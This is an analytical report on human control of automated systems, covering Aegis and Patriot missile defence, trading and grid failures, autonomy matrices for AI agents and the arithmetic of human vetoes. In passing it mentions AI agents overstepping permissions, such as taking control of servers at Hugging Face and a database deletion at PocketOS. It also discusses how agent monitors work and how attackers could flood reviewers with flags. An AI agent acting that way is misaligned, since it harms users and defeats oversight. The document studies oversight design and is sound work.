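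The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (Aegis)* (2025), the job standard for the sailors who operate Aegis, lists developing, entering, activating and validating doctrine statements as separate tasks. Validation is assigned to a higher pay grade than the other three. Knight Capital had no such check when a technician failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers.

In a demonstration at the Navy's Aegis training centre, a crew took well under a minute to target a simulated threat and launch a missile by hand. Semi-Auto mode cut that time by more than half, and in Auto-Special mode the system launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a crew that first sees one 30 kilometres away has about 30 seconds before it arrives. The interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile, so firing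 by hand would probably be too slow.

Even in Auto-Special, the crew in the demonstration kept the key off until the threat appeared and turned it off again after the launch. They could also destroy the interceptor in flight. Someone must turn the key before the first shot, but doing so permits Aegis to fire at every object that meets the conditions rather than at a particular target. The order that readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 also gave permission to fire, but the officer who gave it apparently did not realise this. Aegis crews, by contrast, practise with the key and know what turning it permits.

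The two systems also differ in who sets the rules. Patriot's designers had written its rules years before the war, and the soldiers operating it could choose only among a few modes. An Aegis captain, who has usually spent many years on such ships, approves rules for a particular voyage.

A doctrine statement can keep the computer from firing, but it does not stop a captain from firing by hand. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter. The captain ordered it shot down, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a commercial route and sending a civilian IFF reply, so a doctrine statement that excluded such aircraft would have kept the computer from firing at it automatically.

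### The parts of an advance rule

A complete advance rule specifies what triggers it, what action it permits, its limits on place, time and size, when it expires, who may suspend it, and what happens by default when it doesn't apply. The table gives two examples. One is an invented Aegis statement. The other covers an AI agent that removes fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes. That example comes from Zeltser, but its limits and default are invented.

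| Part | Ship defence | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An object below 1,000 feet flies towards the ship faster than 500 knots and sends no friendly IFF reply | The agent judges a delivered message to be fraudulent |
| Permitted action | Launch two interceptors at it | Move the message to a quarantine |
| Limits | Within 30 km of the ship, on the side facing the hostile coast, for one watch | One company's mailboxes, at most 50 messages an hour |
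| Expiry | The ship leaves the region | A fixed date, or a significant change to the AI model |
| Who may suspend it | The captain, or the tactical action officer with the key | The person who answers for the agent's actions |
| Default | No launch without an order | The agent recommends and a person acts |

The default is easy to overlook because it matters only when everything else has lapsed or failed. Montgomery imagines a destroyer patrolling near a disputed reef in peacetime, with Aegis set to wait for approval and the key turned off. Supersonic missiles appear with less than five seconds to spare, and the ship is lost. If the default were to fire, a faulty radar track could start a war. Montgomery thinks the Navy relies too heavily on human approval, and that this will become more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. But a default of not firing is reasonable for a ship that expects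 no attack, as long as the captain can change it quickly if the danger rises.

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, published in August 2026, is a written record of such grants. Each row covers one kind of security work and records five decisions: how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey in which 41 per cent of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39 per cent reported using it informally with no policy.

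The matrix sets the AI's independence separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Its five levels are manual, advisory, supervised, conditional and independent. Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the largest, because the AI then no longer needs approval for each action. Baum and Laux drew their most important boundary at the same point.

In a shorter account for SANS, Zeltser explains how a grant of autonomy can change. At first, a person might approve every removal the email agent makes, and the agent could be given more freedom after a good record. It would lose that freedom if it removed two legitimate messages in a quarter. A new version of the model would also reopen the decision, because the record belongs to the old version. The agent can work alone sooner if it quarantines messages instead of deleting them, since an administrator can restore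 quarantined messages.

The five columns don't include a default, so if a row expires over a weekend and nobody has decided what happens next, the agent may carry on. The matrix also has no effect until someone enters its decisions in the software's permission settings or arranges a manual check. Knight, for example, had a written $2 million limit that nobody had connected to its order system.

### Rules and standards

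Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. By this definition, "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard and a $2 million limit is a rule.

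Writing a rule costs more at the start, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while applying a standard costs more each time. If writing a rule costs *F*, and each use costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard, the rule is cheaper over *n* uses when

*n* > *F* / (*s* − *r*).

If a rule takes 400 hours to write and test but no time to apply, and judging one case under a standard takes two hours, the rule saves time overall after 200 cases. By Kaplow's reasoning, rules therefore suit frequent, similar events, and standards suit rare, varied ones.

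Missile attacks are rare and varied, so if effort were the only concern, a ship should use a standard and leave the captain to judge each case. But nobody has time to judge when the fastest missiles attack, so the crew must spend months writing rules for an attack that may never come. That effort is a reason to doubt that organisations will keep doing it well.

Kaplow also examines how rules cover too much or too little. The ship defence rule in the table covers too much, because a friendly fighter flying low and fast with a broken transponder meets every condition. It also covers too little, because a slow attack drone does not meet the speed condition. Adding conditions can reduce both errors, but more detailed rules are harder for a crew to understand and test. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a rule is as a separate question from whether lawmakers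 or courts supply the detail.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. Diplomats took it up at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says it still has no agreed definition. The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and vague.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known attempt to make the idea of meaningful human control precise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. From this they derive two conditions for machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human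 moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper moral understanding of those actions.

Neither condition requires anyone to be able to intervene while the machine runs. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends more on how closely the machine's behaviour follows people's reasons than on a direct causal link such as a steering wheel. A well-made rule may therefore provide meaningful control with nobody watching, and a supervisor may lack it despite having a stop button.

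An Aegis statement that excludes aircraft sending a civilian reply tracks one important reason not to fire, that the aircraft may be carrying passengers, but only while the transponder works. Tracing is easier on an Aegis ship, because the captain approved the statement and should understand both the rule and the waters. With Patriot in 2003, the designers understood the classification criteria and the crews knew something of the local situation, but it is hard to name one person who understood both.

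The theory leaves open whose reasons count. A captain has reasons to protect the ship, an airline passenger has reasons to be left alone, and a rule that tracks the captain's reasons perfectly may ignore the passenger's. It is also easier to judge after an accident whether a system responded to the right reasons than to specify them all beforehand. Tracking is therefore rather like one of Kaplow's standards, and an engineer still has to turn it into rules.

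### The Red Cross's limits on weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed more specific limits. Its current proposal (ICRC, 2026) is a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of operation, and would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

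Most of these correspond to parts of an advance rule. Types of target are part of the trigger, and duration, scale and area are the rule's limits. The restriction to places without civilians is the most demanding. It would allow an Aegis ship to use Auto-Special in an empty ocean but apparently not in the Strait of Hormuz, which airliners cross every day and where the ship may be most likely to need it.

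The Red Cross does not regard limits fixed beforehand as sufficient and would keep live supervision as well. A 2020 report it published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly combined control over the weapon's settings, control over the environment and control through the way people and the weapon interact. Controlling the environment can make a simple rule safer. For example, if a navy keeps friendly aircraft out of a zone, a rule to fire at anything fast inside it needs fewer conditions.

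### Where advance rules fail

Some cases arise that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Liu and Xu describe a "rule blind zone", in which the environment has changed beyond what the rules cover and the machine depends on people's flexible judgement. Simulation can find some of these cases before a rule goes into use, but a simulation contains only the cases that people thought to include. Aegis crews also test their statements against the real traffic around the ship, but this shows only whether the rules would fire at something present that day. A cautious default doesn't always help, because a ship would expect no IFF reply from either a hostile missile or a friendly aircraft with a fault.

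In a similar incident in the Red Sea in December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the IFF equipment and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the ship's crew wrongly believed both were working. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had labelled the jets "unknown" and its crew took them for anti-ship missiles. In these accounts the people on board made the mistake, as on the *Vincennes*, but a doctrine statement that relied on the same failed equipment would have worked from no better information.

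Rules also interact, sometimes within a single ship. Combat systems operators told Montgomery that they distrusted Aegis partly because they did not understand how its doctrine statements worked together. A crew that can switch twenty statements on and off separately has more than a million possible combinations, too many to test. Grouping the statements into packages that a captain activates with one button reduces the combinations to a few, which the crew can test for overlaps.

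No single captain can do this when the rules belong to separate organisations, as the protection settings of power plants did in Spain. Releasing a new rule in stages helps in part, because a bad rule then does less damage. This works well for faults that appear on a single machine, such as the one in CrowdStrike's update, but badly for cascades, because a trial at ten power plants may show nothing wrong with a setting that can bring down the grid when a thousand plants use it. Someone also has to see all the rules together, and joint exercises can help with that. The *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and a strike group official complained that their joint training had been too short to learn from.

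Another weakness is that rules can stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Power Peg remained on Knight's servers for nine years after the firm had stopped using it. Montgomery writes that Aegis crews should update their statements when they enter a new region, but the crews have to remember to do so. An expiry date forces a decision even if everyone has forgotten the rule, but it may fall at a bad moment, such as the middle of an attack. A weapon's rules may therefore be better set to expire after an event, such as leaving a region, than on a date. Renewal can also become as routine as approving an agent's requests. An organisation with 500 rules that expire every year must review about two every working day, and a tired reviewer may renew them all without reading them.

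The most serious objection is moral, because the person who writes a rule is far from the harm it does. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* notes that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on an Australian website for military professionals, argues that decisions made earlier cannot substitute for control during use, and suggests that militaries may need to run autonomous weapons at human speed. This is a good argument about weapons that attack, because a commander can often wait, but not about defending a ship that will be hit in 30 seconds.

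Commanders also vary widely in how far they are from the rules they rely on. An Aegis captain is on board, knows the region and will be there when the missile launches. Commanders who use AI to find targets may be much further from the rules that select those targets. The Cove describes Australian commanders who must answer for AI recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed, with ninety seconds to decide. Naming them as accountable does little to meet the tracing condition because, although they are close to the strike, they are far from the reasoning behind it.

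Reviewing every activation makes a rule's author confront its consequences. After the *Gettysburg* incident, the Navy produced a 152-page investigation report, removed the captain and spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The investigating officer recommended sending the report to dozens of units. But the Navy did not release it until a year later, and blacked out many conclusions, including those on accountability, so outsiders cannot fully judge what the investigation changed. Some of the airmen had already complained that nobody was correcting the problem. Reviews also cannot undo deaths, and an organisation that reviews a rule only when it fires will miss the occasions when the rule should have fired and did not.

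### Governing a learned model

People can read the rules considered so far. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts older weapons such as Aegis and Patriot with newer ones that use learned models. The older systems run on deterministic if-then code, so engineers can in principle specify everything they will do. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody can list its rules. The contrast is less sharp in practice, since Aegis operators do not fully understand their own statements. But after an accident an investigator can find out which statement fired, whereas a learned model may have no comparable line to find.

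People can still put rules around such a model. A price limit, a narrow credential or a ban on firing outside a certain area works even if nobody understands how the model chose its action, because ordinary software checks the action itself. These rules cap the damage but do not control the choices the model makes within them, which for a weapon may include whether to fire at a tank or a school bus.

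The difficulty is greatest when the model supplies the trigger. If a learned classifier decides what counts as a missile, most of the content of the rule "Fire if the object is a missile" is in the classifier, and people have to rely on test results. If a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 perfect tests, it might still misjudge one aircraft in 1,000. At that rate, most of the tracks that Patriot classified as missiles in Iraq would have been false. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 perfect tests, and the result holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Testers have to start again when a model is retrained, which is why Zeltser reopens a grant when the model changes.

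Learned models can also apply a standard at speed, which older machines could not do. Anthropic's screening model judges whether a user would have wanted a coding agent's action, and no list of forbidden commands could settle that. In Kaplow's terms, the standard gets its content at the moment of action, from the model instead of a judge. The screening model did far better than Anthropic's human testers but still missed some real cases of overreach. Those misses may be acceptable for a programmer with good backups, who can also put a fixed rule in front of the model for the few actions that nobody can undo. They would not be acceptable for a missile battery, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that people cannot predict or explain would probably rule out many weapons fired by learned models.

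## When a veto can still work

Some situations will always fall outside the rules people wrote in advance, and then the last protection is a person who can stop the machine. The table compares how much of that protection existed in ten cases. Where no investigator measured a response time, the one listed is a rough estimate for a prepared person.

| Case | Veto window | Realistic response time | What the person could see | Could anyone undo the action? | Mode on paper | Mode in fact |
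|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Seconds to hold fire, longer to check by radio | A missile symbol and no friendly reply | Only by aborting the interceptor in flight | Probably in the loop | In the loop, with only the computer's classification |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Under 10 seconds after launch | More than 10 seconds | A convincing false track | Only by aborting the interceptor in flight | On the loop, with launchers on standby | Out of the loop once the launchers were ready |
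| E-Mini crash, 2010 | About 4.5 minutes | Minutes to judge the cause | Falling prices, some of them out of date | Exchanges cancelled some share trades | On the loop, each firm for its own programs | Out of the loop for the market as a whole |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes to stop the run | 1 to 5 minutes with a rehearsed stop | Growing positions, but not their source | No | On the loop | On the loop, with no procedure for stopping |
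| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 81 seconds | About 25 seconds for each switching action | Voltage on the main network, but not the output of small generators | No, once plants had disconnected | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Ohio blackout, 2003 | About 1 hour | Up to 30 minutes | Screens without alarms | No, once the cascade began | On the loop | On the loop, but unaware |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nearly 5 hours before the agents fully controlled some servers | Minutes, if someone answers a page | An alert not rated critical | Partly, by rebuilding servers | In the loop | In the loop, but nobody received a page in time |
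| Überlingen, 2002 | 36 seconds | About 8 seconds | Opposite instructions from TCAS and the controller | Yes, for most of the 36 seconds | In the loop | In the loop, with no agreed priority |
| Auto GCAS recovery | A few seconds | About 1.5 seconds | The aircraft rolling upright and pulling up | Yes | On the loop | On the loop, if the pilot is conscious |
| PocketOS deletion, 2026 | 9 seconds | More than 9 seconds | One telling word in a technical command | Only the hosting company, days later | In the loop | Out of the loop |

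At Knight, in Ohio, at Hugging Face and over Überlingen, a prepared person would have had time to intervene, but the veto still failed because people could not see what was wrong, had no agreed way to act, or were not paged. In Spain and at PocketOS, people were in the loop only on paper. This is dangerous because an organisation that believes a person is in control has little reason to set up an automatic safeguard instead.

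### How often a veto succeeds

To stop a wrong action, a person must notice it, respond in time and judge it correctly. The chance that a veto works is the product of three chances, each of which assumes success at the earlier steps:

*P*(veto works) = *P*(notices) × *P*(in time) × *P*(judges rightly)

With chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the overall chance of stopping a wrong action is 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of wrong actions go ahead. Improving the weakest factor helps most. Perfect noticing would raise the overall chance only to 0.40, while raising the chance of being in time from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.65.

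The factors also affect one another. If the supervisor thinks longer about each case, the chance of judging correctly might rise to 0.95 while the chance of acting in time falls to 0.35. The veto then works only 30 per cent of the time.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, adds that the person must be able and authorised to act, and that a suitable intervention must be available. If both conditions hold nine times out of ten, the original 0.36 falls to 0.32.

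### Why the average response time misleads

A veto can come too late even when the average response time is shorter than the window, because many responses take longer than the average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews research on drivers who take over from automation. In one study it lists, older drivers who were reading when the warning came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

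Response times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these drivers' times followed a lognormal distribution, a common curve with such a tail, about 29 per cent would miss a five-second window. The window would have to last about ten seconds for only 1 per cent to miss it. Fewer might miss a real five-second deadline, because these drivers faced no urgent danger and people respond faster when they are in danger.

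Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found across 129 takeover studies that response times tend to vary more in tasks with a longer average response. A designer who adds the same two seconds of margin to every window will therefore leave too little for the hardest tasks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws a useful distinction between feasible and reliable actions in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide to what operators can do by hand during a fire. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if it succeeds only once in three attempts. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. The NRC wants extra time for smoke, locked doors, faulty radios and differences between people, because a demonstration on a normal day includes few of these.

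Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes how analysts calculate the margin. They take the time from the initial event to the damage and subtract the delay before the first warning sign, the median response time and the time needed to carry out the action. Half of responses are slower than the median, so a crew with zero margin would be late about half the time, which is the 0.5 in the calculation above. A veto with that margin is feasible but not reliable.

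### When most stops are mistakes

Supervisors also stop actions that were right. Suppose a machine takes 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is wrong. A supervisor who stops 90 per cent of the wrong actions and 1 per cent of the right ones stops 90 wrong actions and 999 right ones, so only about 8 per cent of the stops are justified.

Catching more of the wrong actions would hardly change this. Even if the supervisor stopped every wrong action, only about 9 per cent of stops would be justified. For half of them to be justified, the supervisor would have to stop fewer than one right action in 1,000. With the original figures, the vetoes are worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 11 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. That is likely when the wrong action would delete a company's database, but not when a mistaken stop would let a real missile through.

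Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, make the same argument about cars. Even a sensitive warning system with a low false alarm rate produces mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, call the result a "cry-wolf effect", in which people start to ignore automated advice. False alarms are even more likely with AI agents, because it is easier for monitoring software to detect an unusual action than a bad one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a signal that separates the two as a requirement for supervising agents.

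Signal detection theory, a model of how people tell a signal from background noise, separates a person's ability to distinguish two cases from the amount of evidence they want before acting. A supervisor whose stops keep turning out to be mistakes will probably want more evidence. In the standard version of the model, if the supervisor's ability stays the same and mistaken stops fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of right actions, the supervisor will stop only about 70 per cent of wrong actions. About 41 per cent of stops are then justified, but 30 of every 100 wrong actions go ahead instead of 10.

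People who search images for rare targets become more reluctant in a similar way. In a simulated baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50 to 1 per cent made people four times as likely to miss one, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of them. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear in well below 1 per cent of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

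The 90 per cent in the calculation is therefore optimistic for someone who sees one wrong action in 1,000. Judging a machine's action differs from searching a picture, but both require people to keep looking for something that almost never appears.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

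### Ways to lengthen the window

Designers can do little to make people respond faster, but they can change when and how the machine acts.

The simplest change is to delay the action, as Railway now does with deletions. If an agent takes 500 actions and each waits 30 seconds for a person, the delays total more than four hours. If only the 0.8 per cent that Anthropic considers irreversible have to wait, the total is two minutes. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies this idea to agents that use web browsers, asking for confirmation only when the agent is about to commit to something. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes reviews that pause only the action in question.

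When people have more time to respond, they use some of it by responding more slowly. In a review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with a three-second window took 1.14 seconds on average to respond, while those with seven seconds took 3.04, so slower responses used up almost half of the extra four seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the window grows beyond the time a driver needs, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. The greater drawback of a delay is that it also gives an opponent time, so a security team that waits 20 minutes to isolate a server gives the intruder 20 minutes too.

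If an action is reversible, a person can correct it after the machine has taken it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, ranks reversibility above every other criterion for granting autonomy because it "converts an error into a cost". The framework would let software isolate a working server without approval only if the organisation has tested a way to restore it automatically. A temporary block needs no reversal, because it ends by itself unless someone renews it. But a mistaken action does harm until someone reverses it, and an attacker can wait for a temporary block to end.

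Pausing an action requires less evidence than cancelling it, since the person can still let it continue. If a mistaken pause does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken cancellation, the break-even point in the earlier calculation falls from about 11 times the harm of a mistaken cancellation to about 1.1 times.

Pauses can also remove the slowest part of a response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the response to a misbehaving AI agent into three delays: until monitoring software flags it, until a person starts a review, and until someone fixes the problem. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, these delays took 15 minutes, three minutes and two and a half hours. Faster detection could have saved at most 15 minutes. An automatic pause when the software raised the flag would have stopped the run after 15 minutes instead of about 168.

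Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. If every flag paused an agent, almost all of those agents would stay paused unless another program released them. Automatic pauses therefore suit only the most serious flags.

Earlier warnings give people more time but are more often unnecessary. In a thesis on collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones calls this a fundamental trade-off because frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust. If warning earlier raises the share of correct actions that are mistakenly stopped from 1 to 2 per cent, the share of stops that are justified falls from about 8 to 4 per cent.

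A person who cannot veto individual actions may still be able to veto the mode that allows them, as an Aegis captain does by turning the key off. OpenAI similarly paused the internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilt its monitoring. A supervisor can base this decision on evidence from many actions. If a machine takes 200 actions an hour and one in 1,000 is normally wrong, three or more wrong actions in an hour should happen by chance only about once in 870 hours. A supervisor who sees three has good reason to switch off the automatic mode, even if no single error was clear at the time.

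Vetoing a mode means losing everything the machine was doing well. A veto also can't prevent the first wrong actions, so it is a poor remedy where one mistake can kill.

### Where the cases differ

| Field | Does an opponent set the pace? | Is stopping safe? | Does failure spread? | Most useful veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Yes | No, the missile may hit | Sometimes, when units share a false track | Over the mode and area, before an attack |
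| Trading | Partly, because rivals gain when a firm waits | Usually, at some cost to customers | Yes, through prices | Over a firm's program or the whole market |
| Power grids | No | No, supply must match demand | Yes, within seconds | Over the next day's plan |
| Cyber defence | Yes | It depends on the system | Yes | Over an isolation, after the software has acted |
| Airliner collisions | No | No, the aircraft must manoeuvre | No | Over a manoeuvre that would itself be dangerous |
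| Coding agents | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes, to other systems | Over irreversible actions, before they happen |

The most important factor is whether the machine can stop safely, because that determines what it should do when nobody answers. If a coding agent waits all night for approval, its user loses a night's work, but if a missile battery waits, the people it is defending may die. Requiring approval before the battery fires prevents some wrong shots but also causes some missed interceptions.

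An opponent can exploit a slow response and also overload the supervisor. If an attacker triggered 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years at that pace. Staff would work faster in an emergency, but the attacker only needs them to fall behind for a few hours.

When a failure spreads, a veto that comes too late to stop the first action can still limit the total damage, but only if it cuts the connections along which the failure travels. Knight's staff could have done this by disconnecting the router. In Spain, once plants had disconnected, nobody could have prevented the effect on the voltage, so spare capacity to absorb reactive power had to be ready beforehand.

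### A test for a real veto

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats approval as little more than a formality if the reviewer lacks good evidence, has too little time to study it, or has no authority or practical way to change what happens. Together with the calculations above, these conditions suggest five questions for anyone who claims that a person can veto a machine:

1. Can the person see evidence that an action is wrong, apart from the machine's own conclusion?
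2. Is the window longer than slow responders need, counting from the first visible sign until the stop takes effect?
3. Can the person stop the machine without asking permission or finding the cause first?
4. Does stopping leave the system in a safe state?
5. Do records show that people have stopped wrong actions in time?

One "no" is enough to make the veto doubtful. Ohio's operators fail on the first question and Knight's staff on the third.

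The second question can be answered from logged response times. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the window, but half of responses take longer than the median. A stricter test would use the time within which 95 per cent of responses finish. The log should include nights, weekends and busy periods, and each response should be timed until the machine has stopped.

Drills provide evidence of how crews would handle rare emergencies, and the NRC wants crews to demonstrate their manual actions periodically. But even thirty successes in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Announced drills are weaker evidence still, because the crew is expecting the alarm.

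Planted errors test noticing and judgement as well as speed. American airport security, for example, projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test their human reviewers with planted flaws, and report that nobody has yet published such a test. They note that reviewers would probably do better in these tests than in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted errors may measure vigilance more than they improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

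Ordinary logs can show that a supervisor is not using a veto. Suppose a supervisor has reviewed 5,000 actions by a machine known to be wrong once in 1,000 times, and has never stopped one. A supervisor who caught 90 per cent of errors would have about a 1 per cent chance of never stopping an action, so this supervisor is almost certainly not checking. Very short reviews are another sign. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in the loop approved an AI system's military targets in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified them.

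Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor on the loop who genuinely monitors the machine may provide better oversight than one who approves actions with little scrutiny. Ghanem hypothesizes that, when there are many actions, checking a sample of those taken within strict limits will catch more errors than approving each one, but this needs testing.

An organisation whose veto fails the test should plan as if nobody could intervene. The nuclear industry has a similar rule. According to GlobalSpec's summary, an American standard sets the time requirements an operator's action must meet before a safety analysis can rely on it, and helps decide which actions must be automatic. Under such a rule, Spain could not have relied on operators to connect enough shunt reactors by hand within 81 seconds.
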